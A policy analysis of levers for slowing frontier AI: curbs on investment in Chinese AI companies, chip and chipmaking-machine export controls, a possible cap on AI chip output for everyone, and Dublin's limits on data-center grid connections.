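Chinese AI companies also raise money on the stock market. Two model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, and two chip designers, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, listed in Hong Kong within eight days of each other in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion. A listing also lets Americans invest, because the Treasury rule exempts publicly traded shares. *U.S. investors are going big on China AI despite concerns in Congress* (Jones and Qu, 2025) describes Americans buying shares in Chinese companies that develop AI, as well as funds that track China's technology sector. Most of that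 money goes to other shareholders rather than to the company, but a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise more.

### How the rule does on the four tests

Capital is the least concentrated link in the loop. The United States is the largest source of AI venture money, with 56% of the world total in 2025 according to the OECD, but it could not cut off funding for Chinese AI by withholding its own. Chinese investors put $17.2 billion into AI worldwide that year, more than the $13.9 billion that Chinese AI companies raised from all sources. Large rounds have fewer possible funders, however. Rounds of over $100 million made up about 73% of AI venture investment, and few investors can lead a round of several billion. In China, the investors who can are mostly state funds and large technology companies, which American rules don't cover.

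Leakage is therefore high, and companies can also reincorporate outside China. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus after it had reincorporated in Singapore, and Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. The October proposal would cover companies that Chinese persons control or whose main business is in China, wherever they are registered.

Even with no leakage, the delay would be small. Suppose the rule costs Chinese AI companies $1 billion a year, which is more than the total of the 2025 deals with foreign investors that Tng and George counted, about $750 million. Alibaba alone pledged in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, so the loss would be at most about 5% of what Chinese companies spend. If their compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, a one-off cut of 5% sets them back two weeks. Foreigners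 play a bigger role in Wang's figures, but even a cut five times as large would set Chinese companies back only two and a half months, and replacement money would shorten that delay.

China Money Network's *China's AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) calls funding a major obstacle and criticizes state funds for preferring later-stage companies. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). Yet the same Stanford report put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7% in March 2026. Wang argues that the supply of funding isn't holding Chinese AI back, and points to data centers in China that run at 20% to 30% of capacity. More American money would probably help individual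 startups without advancing the Chinese frontier much, particularly while export controls limit which chips the money can buy.

State money is an imperfect substitute for American investment. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, and the founder is often personally liable. Startups may respond by choosing quick projects over long research. American investors also brought contacts, management advice and prestige, which the rule deliberately cuts off and a guidance fund can't easily supply. Nobody has measured how much delay this causes.

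Enforcement costs the government little because investors do most of the checking, but the side effects are growing. The proposal would also ban a wide range of biotechnology investments, so American drug companies could lose access to Chinese discoveries that European rivals could still buy. Americans who run foreign companies would have to report certain deals personally, which would give those companies a reason not to hire them.

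### The same tool at home

None of these powers would let Treasury stop an American from investing in OpenAI, because the COINS Act covers deals involving listed foreign countries and the emergency powers behind Biden's order require a foreign interest. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block those that threaten national security. These reviews would cover some of the money invested in American AI companies. American companies received about 75% of the world's AI venture investment in 2025, while American investors supplied 56%, so at least a quarter of what American companies received probably came from abroad.

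To limit domestic investment, the government would have to start from rules written for other purposes, such as those limiting banks' exposure to a single company. A national bank may generally lend one borrower no more than 15% of its capital, plus another 10% against collateral that is easy to sell. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits the largest banks' exposure to any one company to 25% of their capital, and the Federal Reserve may lower that limit if financial stability requires it. A bank with $300 billion of capital could still have $75 billion at risk with one company.

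These caps apply to each borrower, and no law caps lending to a whole industry. Regulators can come close to such a cap by issuing guidance. Since 2006 they have looked harder at banks whose construction loans exceed their capital, and they could treat data center loans the same way without asking Congress. They would have to justify the guidance as protecting banks, and borrowers could raise money outside banks. In 2025 Meta raised about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana, largely by selling bonds to investors through a joint venture with the fund manager Blue Owl.

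Vendor financing is more concentrated. A chip seller can buy shares in its customers, lend to them, or guarantee their income, and they use the money to buy its chips. Nvidia owns shares in the neocloud CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. No general law forbids vendor financing. The Clayton Act lets antitrust agencies challenge share purchases, and sales on condition that the buyer avoids a rival's products, when they may substantially lessen competition. Congress would have to pass a new law to ban vendor financing on the grounds that it speeds up AI. That law would need to cover only a few sellers, but it might not reduce the number of chips in use, because while demand exceeds supply, a chip that a neocloud can't afford goes to a hyperscaler.

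A cap on single investments would also need an act of Congress. The closest existing rule, in the Investment Company Act of 1940, applies to mutual funds that call themselves diversified. For three quarters of its assets, such a fund must keep each holding to 5% of the fund and 10% of the company's voting shares. The rule protects savers and doesn't limit how much a company may raise. If Congress capped each investor at $1 billion, a laboratory that wanted $30 billion would need 30 investors instead of three. Finding them would be slow and awkward for a private company, but much easier for one that sold shares to the public.

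All three measures would most affect OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds, which depend on outside money. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI research from advertising, so a limit on investors could put them in the lead without delaying the frontier much. Their spending now exceeds their cash flow, but they can borrow from thousands of bond funds, which a rule would also have to cover.

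## Chips: export controls on China

Unlike investors, the makers of advanced AI chips are hard to replace. There are few of them, and nearly all are in the United States or in places that depend on its protection. The US government has used this position to hold back Chinese AI through two main controls. One keeps the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories struggle to make good chips. The other keeps out the best finished chips, so Chinese laboratories can't simply buy them.

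### How an AI chip is made

A chip begins as a set of design files describing its physical layout. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The designer sends the files to a factory, or "fab", which prints the pattern in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines do this by projecting light onto a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Fabs name newer processes after smaller lengths, so a 3-nanometre process is newer and denser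 than a 7-nanometre one.

An AI processor also needs a constant supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked on top of each other. In the last step, a packaging plant mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the processors, calls its version CoWoS.

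| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML, all of it |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, 50% of revenue |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | TSMC, nearly all for the leading AI chips |

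The fabrication figure comes from Epoch AI. The memory figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and comes from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), which puts Micron's share at 18%.

### Which step limits output

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has moved several times. In late 2024 it was packaging, and four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC expanded, and in 2025 the shortage shifted to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

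Processors were easier to get in 2025, when the four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers and could outbid the makers of phone chips for more. But in September 2026, TSMC's newest processes and its packaging were all in short supply, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. In December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company had no extra wafers and blamed a shortage of chipmaking machines, according to Shilov (2026), in *Remember his face*.

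Wei had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but memory makers are waiting for the same machines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV equipment. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV and the better DUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) forecasts that wafer and packaging supply will stay tight through 2027 and 2028, and reports that optical parts and circuit boards are also scarce.

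Memory and advanced wafers are both limiting output at the end of 2026, and machines limit how fast either can grow. When supply is limited this way, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to a Chinese company goes to someone else. Export controls then change who owns the world's AI chips without much changing how many there are.

### The refusal to sell EUV machines

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML for well over $100 million. The Dutch government had granted an export licence, but American officials lobbied against the sale and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the most advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and added some older models a year later.

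China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, as Chinese fabs stocked up on the DUV equipment they could still buy. These machines can print finer patterns than their light would normally allow if the fab prints each layer in several passes, but every pass adds cost and another chance of error. If each pass ruined 1% of the chips, the yield (the share of chips that work) for a chip with 20 critical layers would be 82% with one pass per layer and 45% with four.

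SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips this way by 2022, and Huawei used one in a phone in 2023. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found a chip made with a better SMIC process in a Huawei phone, but that process was still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC brought into mass production in 2020. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield for Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had doubled in a year to about 40%.

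American officials told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Some of these chips may contain processors that TSMC made. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such processors through intermediaries, enough for a million 910C chips, which use two each. Huawei's shipments therefore don't reliably show how many chips Chinese fabs can make.

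The 910C is also much weaker than the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) includes one estimate that it runs language models at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and has about a seventh of the recent B300's throughput on low-precision arithmetic. If all 572,000 chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 82,000 B300s on that measure. At an assumed $40,000 each, those B300s would cost $3.3 billion, about 3% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales. The comparison favours Nvidia's newer design, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller.

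Memory is another obstacle. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. At eight stacks per 910C, that would be enough for about 875,000 chips. After that, China had to rely on its stockpiles and domestic production. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei now designs its own HBM.

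China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype earlier that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, though a team that already knows the design works can avoid many failed approaches.

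The control on EUV machines is the easiest to enforce at any link of the loop. ASML shipped 44 of them in 2024. Each is the size of a bus and needs regular visits from the company's engineers, so a smuggler would have trouble moving one and keeping it running. ASML also loses little by not selling to China while other customers are waiting for every machine it makes. So far, the control has delayed Chinese fabrication by at least five years, measured against TSMC. It has delayed Chinese AI much less because Chinese companies have had other sources of chips.

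### The ban on top chips

American rules on finished chips have changed almost every year since 2022. The government sets performance limits, and Nvidia has twice designed a chip for China that fell just within them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia offers versions that exchange data with each other more slowly. |
| October 2023 | New limits, based on computing performance, rule out those versions as well. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
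| December 2024 | Washington restricts sales of HBM. |
| January 2025 | President Biden announces caps on chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdraws them in May, before companies have to comply. |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales. |
| July–August 2025 | It reverses course and agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. |
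| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Formal rules follow in January 2026. |

The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, so the last reversal went well beyond restoring Nvidia's earlier sales. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would keep building on American technology, while a ban would give Huawei a captive market. Opponents replied that Chinese laboratories were short of the compute that the H200 would provide.

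Beijing also resisted Nvidia's chips for its own reasons. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese customs officers held up the H200 in January 2026, but Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch of more than 400,000. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips of all kinds to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei.

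These reversals make it hard to judge the ban. Chinese laboratories could legally buy the H800, which has slower links between chips, in 2023, and the H20 for most of 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

Smuggling has probably been substantial. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers, or roughly 60,000 chips at $40,000 each. The case covers more than one year, but if the charges hold up, the low estimate of 10,000 is hard to believe.

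A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data center in another country, such as Malaysia or Indonesia. The export rules generally allow this because the chips stay with a permitted owner. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had obtained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The withdrawn Biden rule would have limited how many chips such countries could import. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

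Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not depend on smuggled or rented chips. A developer puts millions of questions to a leading American model, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, or word pieces, at a price of $25 per million, the answers would have cost about $800,000, far less than it cost to produce the original model's abilities.

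Sources disagree on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 matched OpenAI's o1 just over four months after o1's release, and that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how. An American official quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can bring a model close to the one it copies, but someone else has to build the original first, and training and running the copy still takes chips.

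### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI with open-weight models, whose internal settings (weights) anyone can download, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

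Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks, but at eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on.

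Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

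All of these measures compare released models. If American laboratories hold back stronger ones, as Raschka points out they may, the true gap is longer. But a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, and a comparison of open-weight models would miss it.

### Did the controls fail?

The first argument that the controls failed is that the gap between the two countries has barely changed. In July 2025 Egan expected it to widen as the controls took hold, provided that technical trends continued. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka puts it at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release in January 2025. 4o4-ai reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

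The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy any chip it wants and designs its own, so a developer can lag by several months without a shortage of chips. Some of the Chinese lag must also come from ordinary causes, such as a late start or fewer experienced researchers.

The opposing case is that Chinese models would be closer, or ahead, without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. Chinese buyers have bought smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's were as good. Chinese chips now have over half of the home market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%,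 but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve, and a laboratory with few chips can train one excellent model and still be unable to sell it widely.

If the controls have left Chinese laboratories with a third of the compute they would otherwise have, and their compute grows fourfold a year, the arithmetic for a one-off cut gives a setback of roughly four to ten months, depending on how far better methods rely on compute. Chinese laboratories are three months behind the American ones, so on these assumptions they would be one to seven months ahead without the controls. That is possible but not very plausible, so either the controls reduced their compute by less than this or something made up for the loss.

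Better methods alone would not have made up for the shortage of compute. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of only 1.3 over 93 days. A laboratory with a third of the leader's compute would therefore need much longer than three months to catch up through better methods. Copying can explain the shorter gap. A laboratory that learns from the leader's outputs and published ideas trails by about as long as the copying takes, and losing some chips adds little to that time if it still has enough for the final training run.

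If this is right, the controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by a few months at most on general benchmarks, and by more where copying is harder. They have done more to limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models. Stricter controls might have a larger effect, since Chinese laboratories have so far always been able to buy many chips legally, smuggle them or rent them.

The net delay to the frontier is about zero, because American laboratories build the most capable systems and, while chips are scarce, every chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to them. The controls may even have brought the frontier forward slightly. They can help with pacing indirectly, by lengthening the gap between American and Chinese models, which would leave more room for a slowdown. The gap is roughly the time American companies would have, if they slowed down, before Chinese models caught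 up. In December 2026 it was about three months on general abilities and twice that in cybersecurity.

### What the controls cost

Enforcing export controls costs little compared with the value of the trade they cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That budget covers every controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2025 the bureau had one officer stationed abroad to check exports across Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which many smuggled chips travel. Doubling the budget would cost less than Nvidia's profit for one day. Tracking chips after sale would also help enforcement.

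Lost sales are larger but harder to count. Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. When Washington stopped H20 sales to China that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it couldn't sell elsewhere, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The write-off was a real loss, but Nvidia probably made up for most of the later sales by using the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. Its total revenue has doubled in the past year. If the chip shortage ended, the cost of staying out of China would rise sharply.

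China has retaliated as well. In October 2025, weeks after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced sweeping export licensing rules for rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. These metals go into magnets for motors and cooling equipment, so new chip rules can now provoke retaliation that harms industries unrelated to AI.

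The longest-lasting downside may be a Chinese chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. The government's main chip investment fund has put in close to $100 billion, according to Egan. Biren's revenue rose nearly twentyfold in the first half of 2026, to $184 million. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take almost all of the country's AI chip market. Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT, a version of its next chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, in the state-run *Global Times*.

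China had been financing its own chip industry since 2014, before the 2022 export controls, but the controls guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's products. This makes the controls less effective over time. It would also make any later attempt to limit the world's chip supply less effective, because the countries that control TSMC and ASML could then have no power over a large part of it.

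### A cap on chips for everyone

To slow frontier AI, governments would have to limit chips for American companies too. The best place to set the limit is packaging or HBM. Packaging is concentrated at TSMC, and the four big American designers used over 90% of TSMC's packaging in 2025, so a cap there would barely affect other products. A cap on wafers would also affect phones, computers and networking equipment, which used most of the advanced wafers that year.

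Freezing chip output takes longer to slow AI than banning new chips does. Suppose, as before, that the industry bought 32 units of chips in the past year, owns 63 and would double its purchases every year. If output stays at 32 a year, the industry owns 94 units after one year instead of 126, a quarter less. After two years it owns 124 instead of 252, about half. At this rate of growth, having half the compute delays AI by a year if better methods depend on compute, but by only a little over three months if they don't.

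A freeze would sharply limit expansion already under way. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports that TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and that TrendForce expected this to reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. A cap imposed a year ago would have roughly halved today's output.

Laboratories could limit the cap's effect on their research by serving fewer customers. If a laboratory used a third of its chips for research and then had only half the chips it expected, it could raise the research share to two thirds and lose no research compute. Its revenue would fall, and investors might object, but a well-funded company could keep this up for some time. Other packagers, such as Intel, would also try to take TSMC's place, so the cap would have to cover them. Huawei could keep growing unless China joined. Huawei's output is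 too small to replace much of Nvidia's soon, though higher world prices would help pay for its expansion.

Like a cartel's quota, the cap would also lead buyers to bid up the price of the remaining chips, so profits at Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers might fall much less than their sales volume. Scarcity has already pushed up memory prices. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of 100 trillion won ($75 billion), according to Hsiao (2026), *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Most of the cost would fall on companies that rent AI computing and on their customers.

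People buying phones and personal computers would gain, because memory makers have shifted so much capacity to AI that prices have soared for everyone else. World DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in one quarter to $192.6 billion, and TrendForce expects contract prices, including those for HBM, to climb another 15–20% in the fourth quarter (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). Phone and computer makers are struggling to absorb further increases. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026).

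A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so each one Nvidia didn't build would free capacity for 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 216 cheap phones with 4 gigabytes each. Nvidia would have to build about 1.6 million fewer B300s to free enough memory for the 353 million cheap phones that IDC expects to disappear. At $40,000 each, those B300s would account for about 15% of Nvidia's annual data center sales at the current rate.

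Relief would take time, because memory makers need months to switch production lines and long-term contracts already commit much of their output. SK Hynix alone has such contracts with 14 major customers. Cloud companies are also buying large amounts of ordinary memory for their servers, and a cap on AI chips would reduce that demand only indirectly. Memory makers are used to booms that end in gluts, so they might cut investment rather than oversupply the phone market. Still, cheaper phones and computers would be an unusual side effect of slowing AI, because they would benefit hundreds of millions of people with no stake in the industry.

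## Electricity: Dublin's limits on grid connections

AI chips need a steady supply of electricity, and a large new customer can wait years for a connection to the grid. A government could slow AI by making that wait longer. No government has done this to slow AI, but Ireland has turned away most new data centers around Dublin since 2021 to protect its power supply. The results show how such a limit works.

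### How Dublin ran out of grid

In the 1980s Ireland built two high-voltage lines to bring power to Dublin from Moneypoint, a power station on the west coast. The lines gave the capital more grid capacity than it needed, and data centers later used up the surplus. By 2021 EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, had agreed to connect data centers likely to need 1,800 megawatts (MW) and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development* in The Irish Times. Peak demand on the whole island is about 7,500 MW.

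In November 2021, after warnings of rolling blackouts, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told EirGrid to consider whether the local grid had room for each data center that applied, whether the data center could generate its own power, and whether it would cut its consumption on request. The environment minister told parliament that this was not a moratorium (Oireachtas, *Data Centres*, 2022). But EirGrid told the industry it would connect no new data centers around Dublin until 2028. It switched to judging applications case by case after the head of the state's investment agency stepped in, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*.

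The retreat made little practical difference. EirGrid had just under 30 applications when the rule came out and closed most of them, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. Contracts it had already signed stayed valid, however, so data centers kept growing:

| Year | Installed data center capacity | Electricity used | Share of national consumption |
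|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.6 GW | 2,182 GWh | 8% |
| 2020 | 1.0 GW | 3,030 GWh | 11% |
| 2022 | 1.3 GW | 5,273 GWh | 18% |
| 2024 | 1.4 GW | 6,973 GWh | 22% |
| 2025 | 1.5 GW | 7,663 GWh | 23% |

The capacity figures come from KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a report for the Irish government, and the consumption figures come from the CSO, the national statistics office. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

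Data centers' electricity use nearly doubled in the four years after the rule. Construction slowed, but it had already peaked in 2020, before the rule, so the rule can't explain all of the slowdown. Its main effect is still to come, because contracts remain for only another 300 MW, and KPMG expects no new data centers to open after 2029 unless EirGrid signs more. Even so, CRU expects data centers to use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034.

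### Where the refused projects went

Amazon moved one project to London, and Microsoft looked at London, Frankfurt and Madrid for two others, according to eMarketer's *Ireland's EirGrid dashes tech giants' cloud dreams with data center moratorium*. In 2025, an industry group lobbying for looser rules claimed that tens of billions of euros were going abroad, as quoted in RTÉ's *Call for clarity on Ireland's data centre policy*.

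KPMG forecasts that Dublin, which has 28% of the capacity in Western Europe's five main hubs, will get only 12% of their growth between 2025 and 2030. If it got 28%, it would add about 730 MW instead of 300, so by this rough estimate the limits may push some 400 MW elsewhere. According to *Power Before Revenue* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use 465 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2030 than in 2025. Running all year, 400 MW would use 3.5 TWh, less than 1% of that increase. Most of the 400 MW will presumably run in another country, so the delay to AI is close to zero.

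### The terms that replaced the freeze

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 rule. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the most power it may draw from the grid, and offer it to the electricity market. It must also cover 80% of its yearly consumption with new Irish renewable projects, and has six years to get them running. According to O'Neill and Loughrey's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, the grid operator can reduce the data center's capacity if the promised generation doesn't appear.

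These terms don't reopen Dublin to new data centers. When a line fails, nearby generators feed current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt the surge. In Dublin these surges could already exceed what the breakers can handle, and the generators that new data centers must bring would make them larger. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) therefore calls the area "fully constrained". It identifies room for 150–300 MW around Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in 6,000 MW.

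Many data centers have turned to the gas network instead. Seventeen planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The regulator warned that their demand would make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. Opponents have challenged the new policy in the High Court on climate grounds.

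### Why delay matters more than price

Governments could also discourage data centers by making electricity dearer. To see how much that would do, take an AI data center that draws one gigawatt. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of building one at $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. Using the lower total, and leaving out staff and maintenance, the yearly bill looks like this:

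| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $35 billion over 6 years | $5.8 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $15 billion over 20 years | $0.8 billion |
| Interest | 8% on half the total, on average | $2.0 billion |
| Electricity | 8.76 TWh at $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.7 billion |
| **Total** | | **$9.3 billion** |

Electricity is about 7.5% of the total cost, so doubling its price raises the total by 7.5%, and a developer with a fixed budget would buy about 7% less compute. If compute otherwise grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as in the earlier examples, that sets the developer back one to three weeks, depending on how much better methods rely on compute. If chips and servers cost half as much, electricity would still be only about 12% of the total.

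A late connection is far more expensive. Equipment that is ready but has no power costs its owner about $715 million a month in interest and lost value, slightly more than a year's electricity bill. Developers will therefore pay a great deal for power that arrives sooner. On the same assumptions, if every new data center opened a year late, AI would fall behind by five months to a year.

### xAI brings its own power plant

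Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines on trailers to power its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had a large enough grid connection. It set up the data center in about four months and began training models there in July 2024 with up to 100,000 Nvidia chips. The chips needed roughly 150 MW, and the grid could supply only a fraction of that at first. A 150 MW grid connection followed in May 2025.

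If power from the turbines cost $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $80, the extra cost over ten months would be about $44 million. By the figures in the table, leaving 150 MW of equipment idle for that long would have cost about $1.1 billion. xAI could have avoided some of that loss by buying the chips later, but it would then have had a weaker model.

Neighbours and environmental groups objected to the pollution. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines operating on the site without air permits, with a total capacity of about 420 MW. In July the county permitted 15 of them, with a total capacity of 247 MW.

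For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators said federal permit rules didn't cover "temporary" turbines, meaning those that ran for less than a year, according to DeSoto County News. E&E News reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that regulators approved 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 GW in March 2026, when roughly 20 turbines were already running.

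The civil rights group NAACP sued in April over 27 turbines. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) reports that the group is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation. At one violation a day, a full year of penalties would cost up to $45 million, about as much as two days of delay at a gigawatt site. If the court counted each turbine separately, the yearly maximum would be $1.2 billion, which might change a developer's plans.

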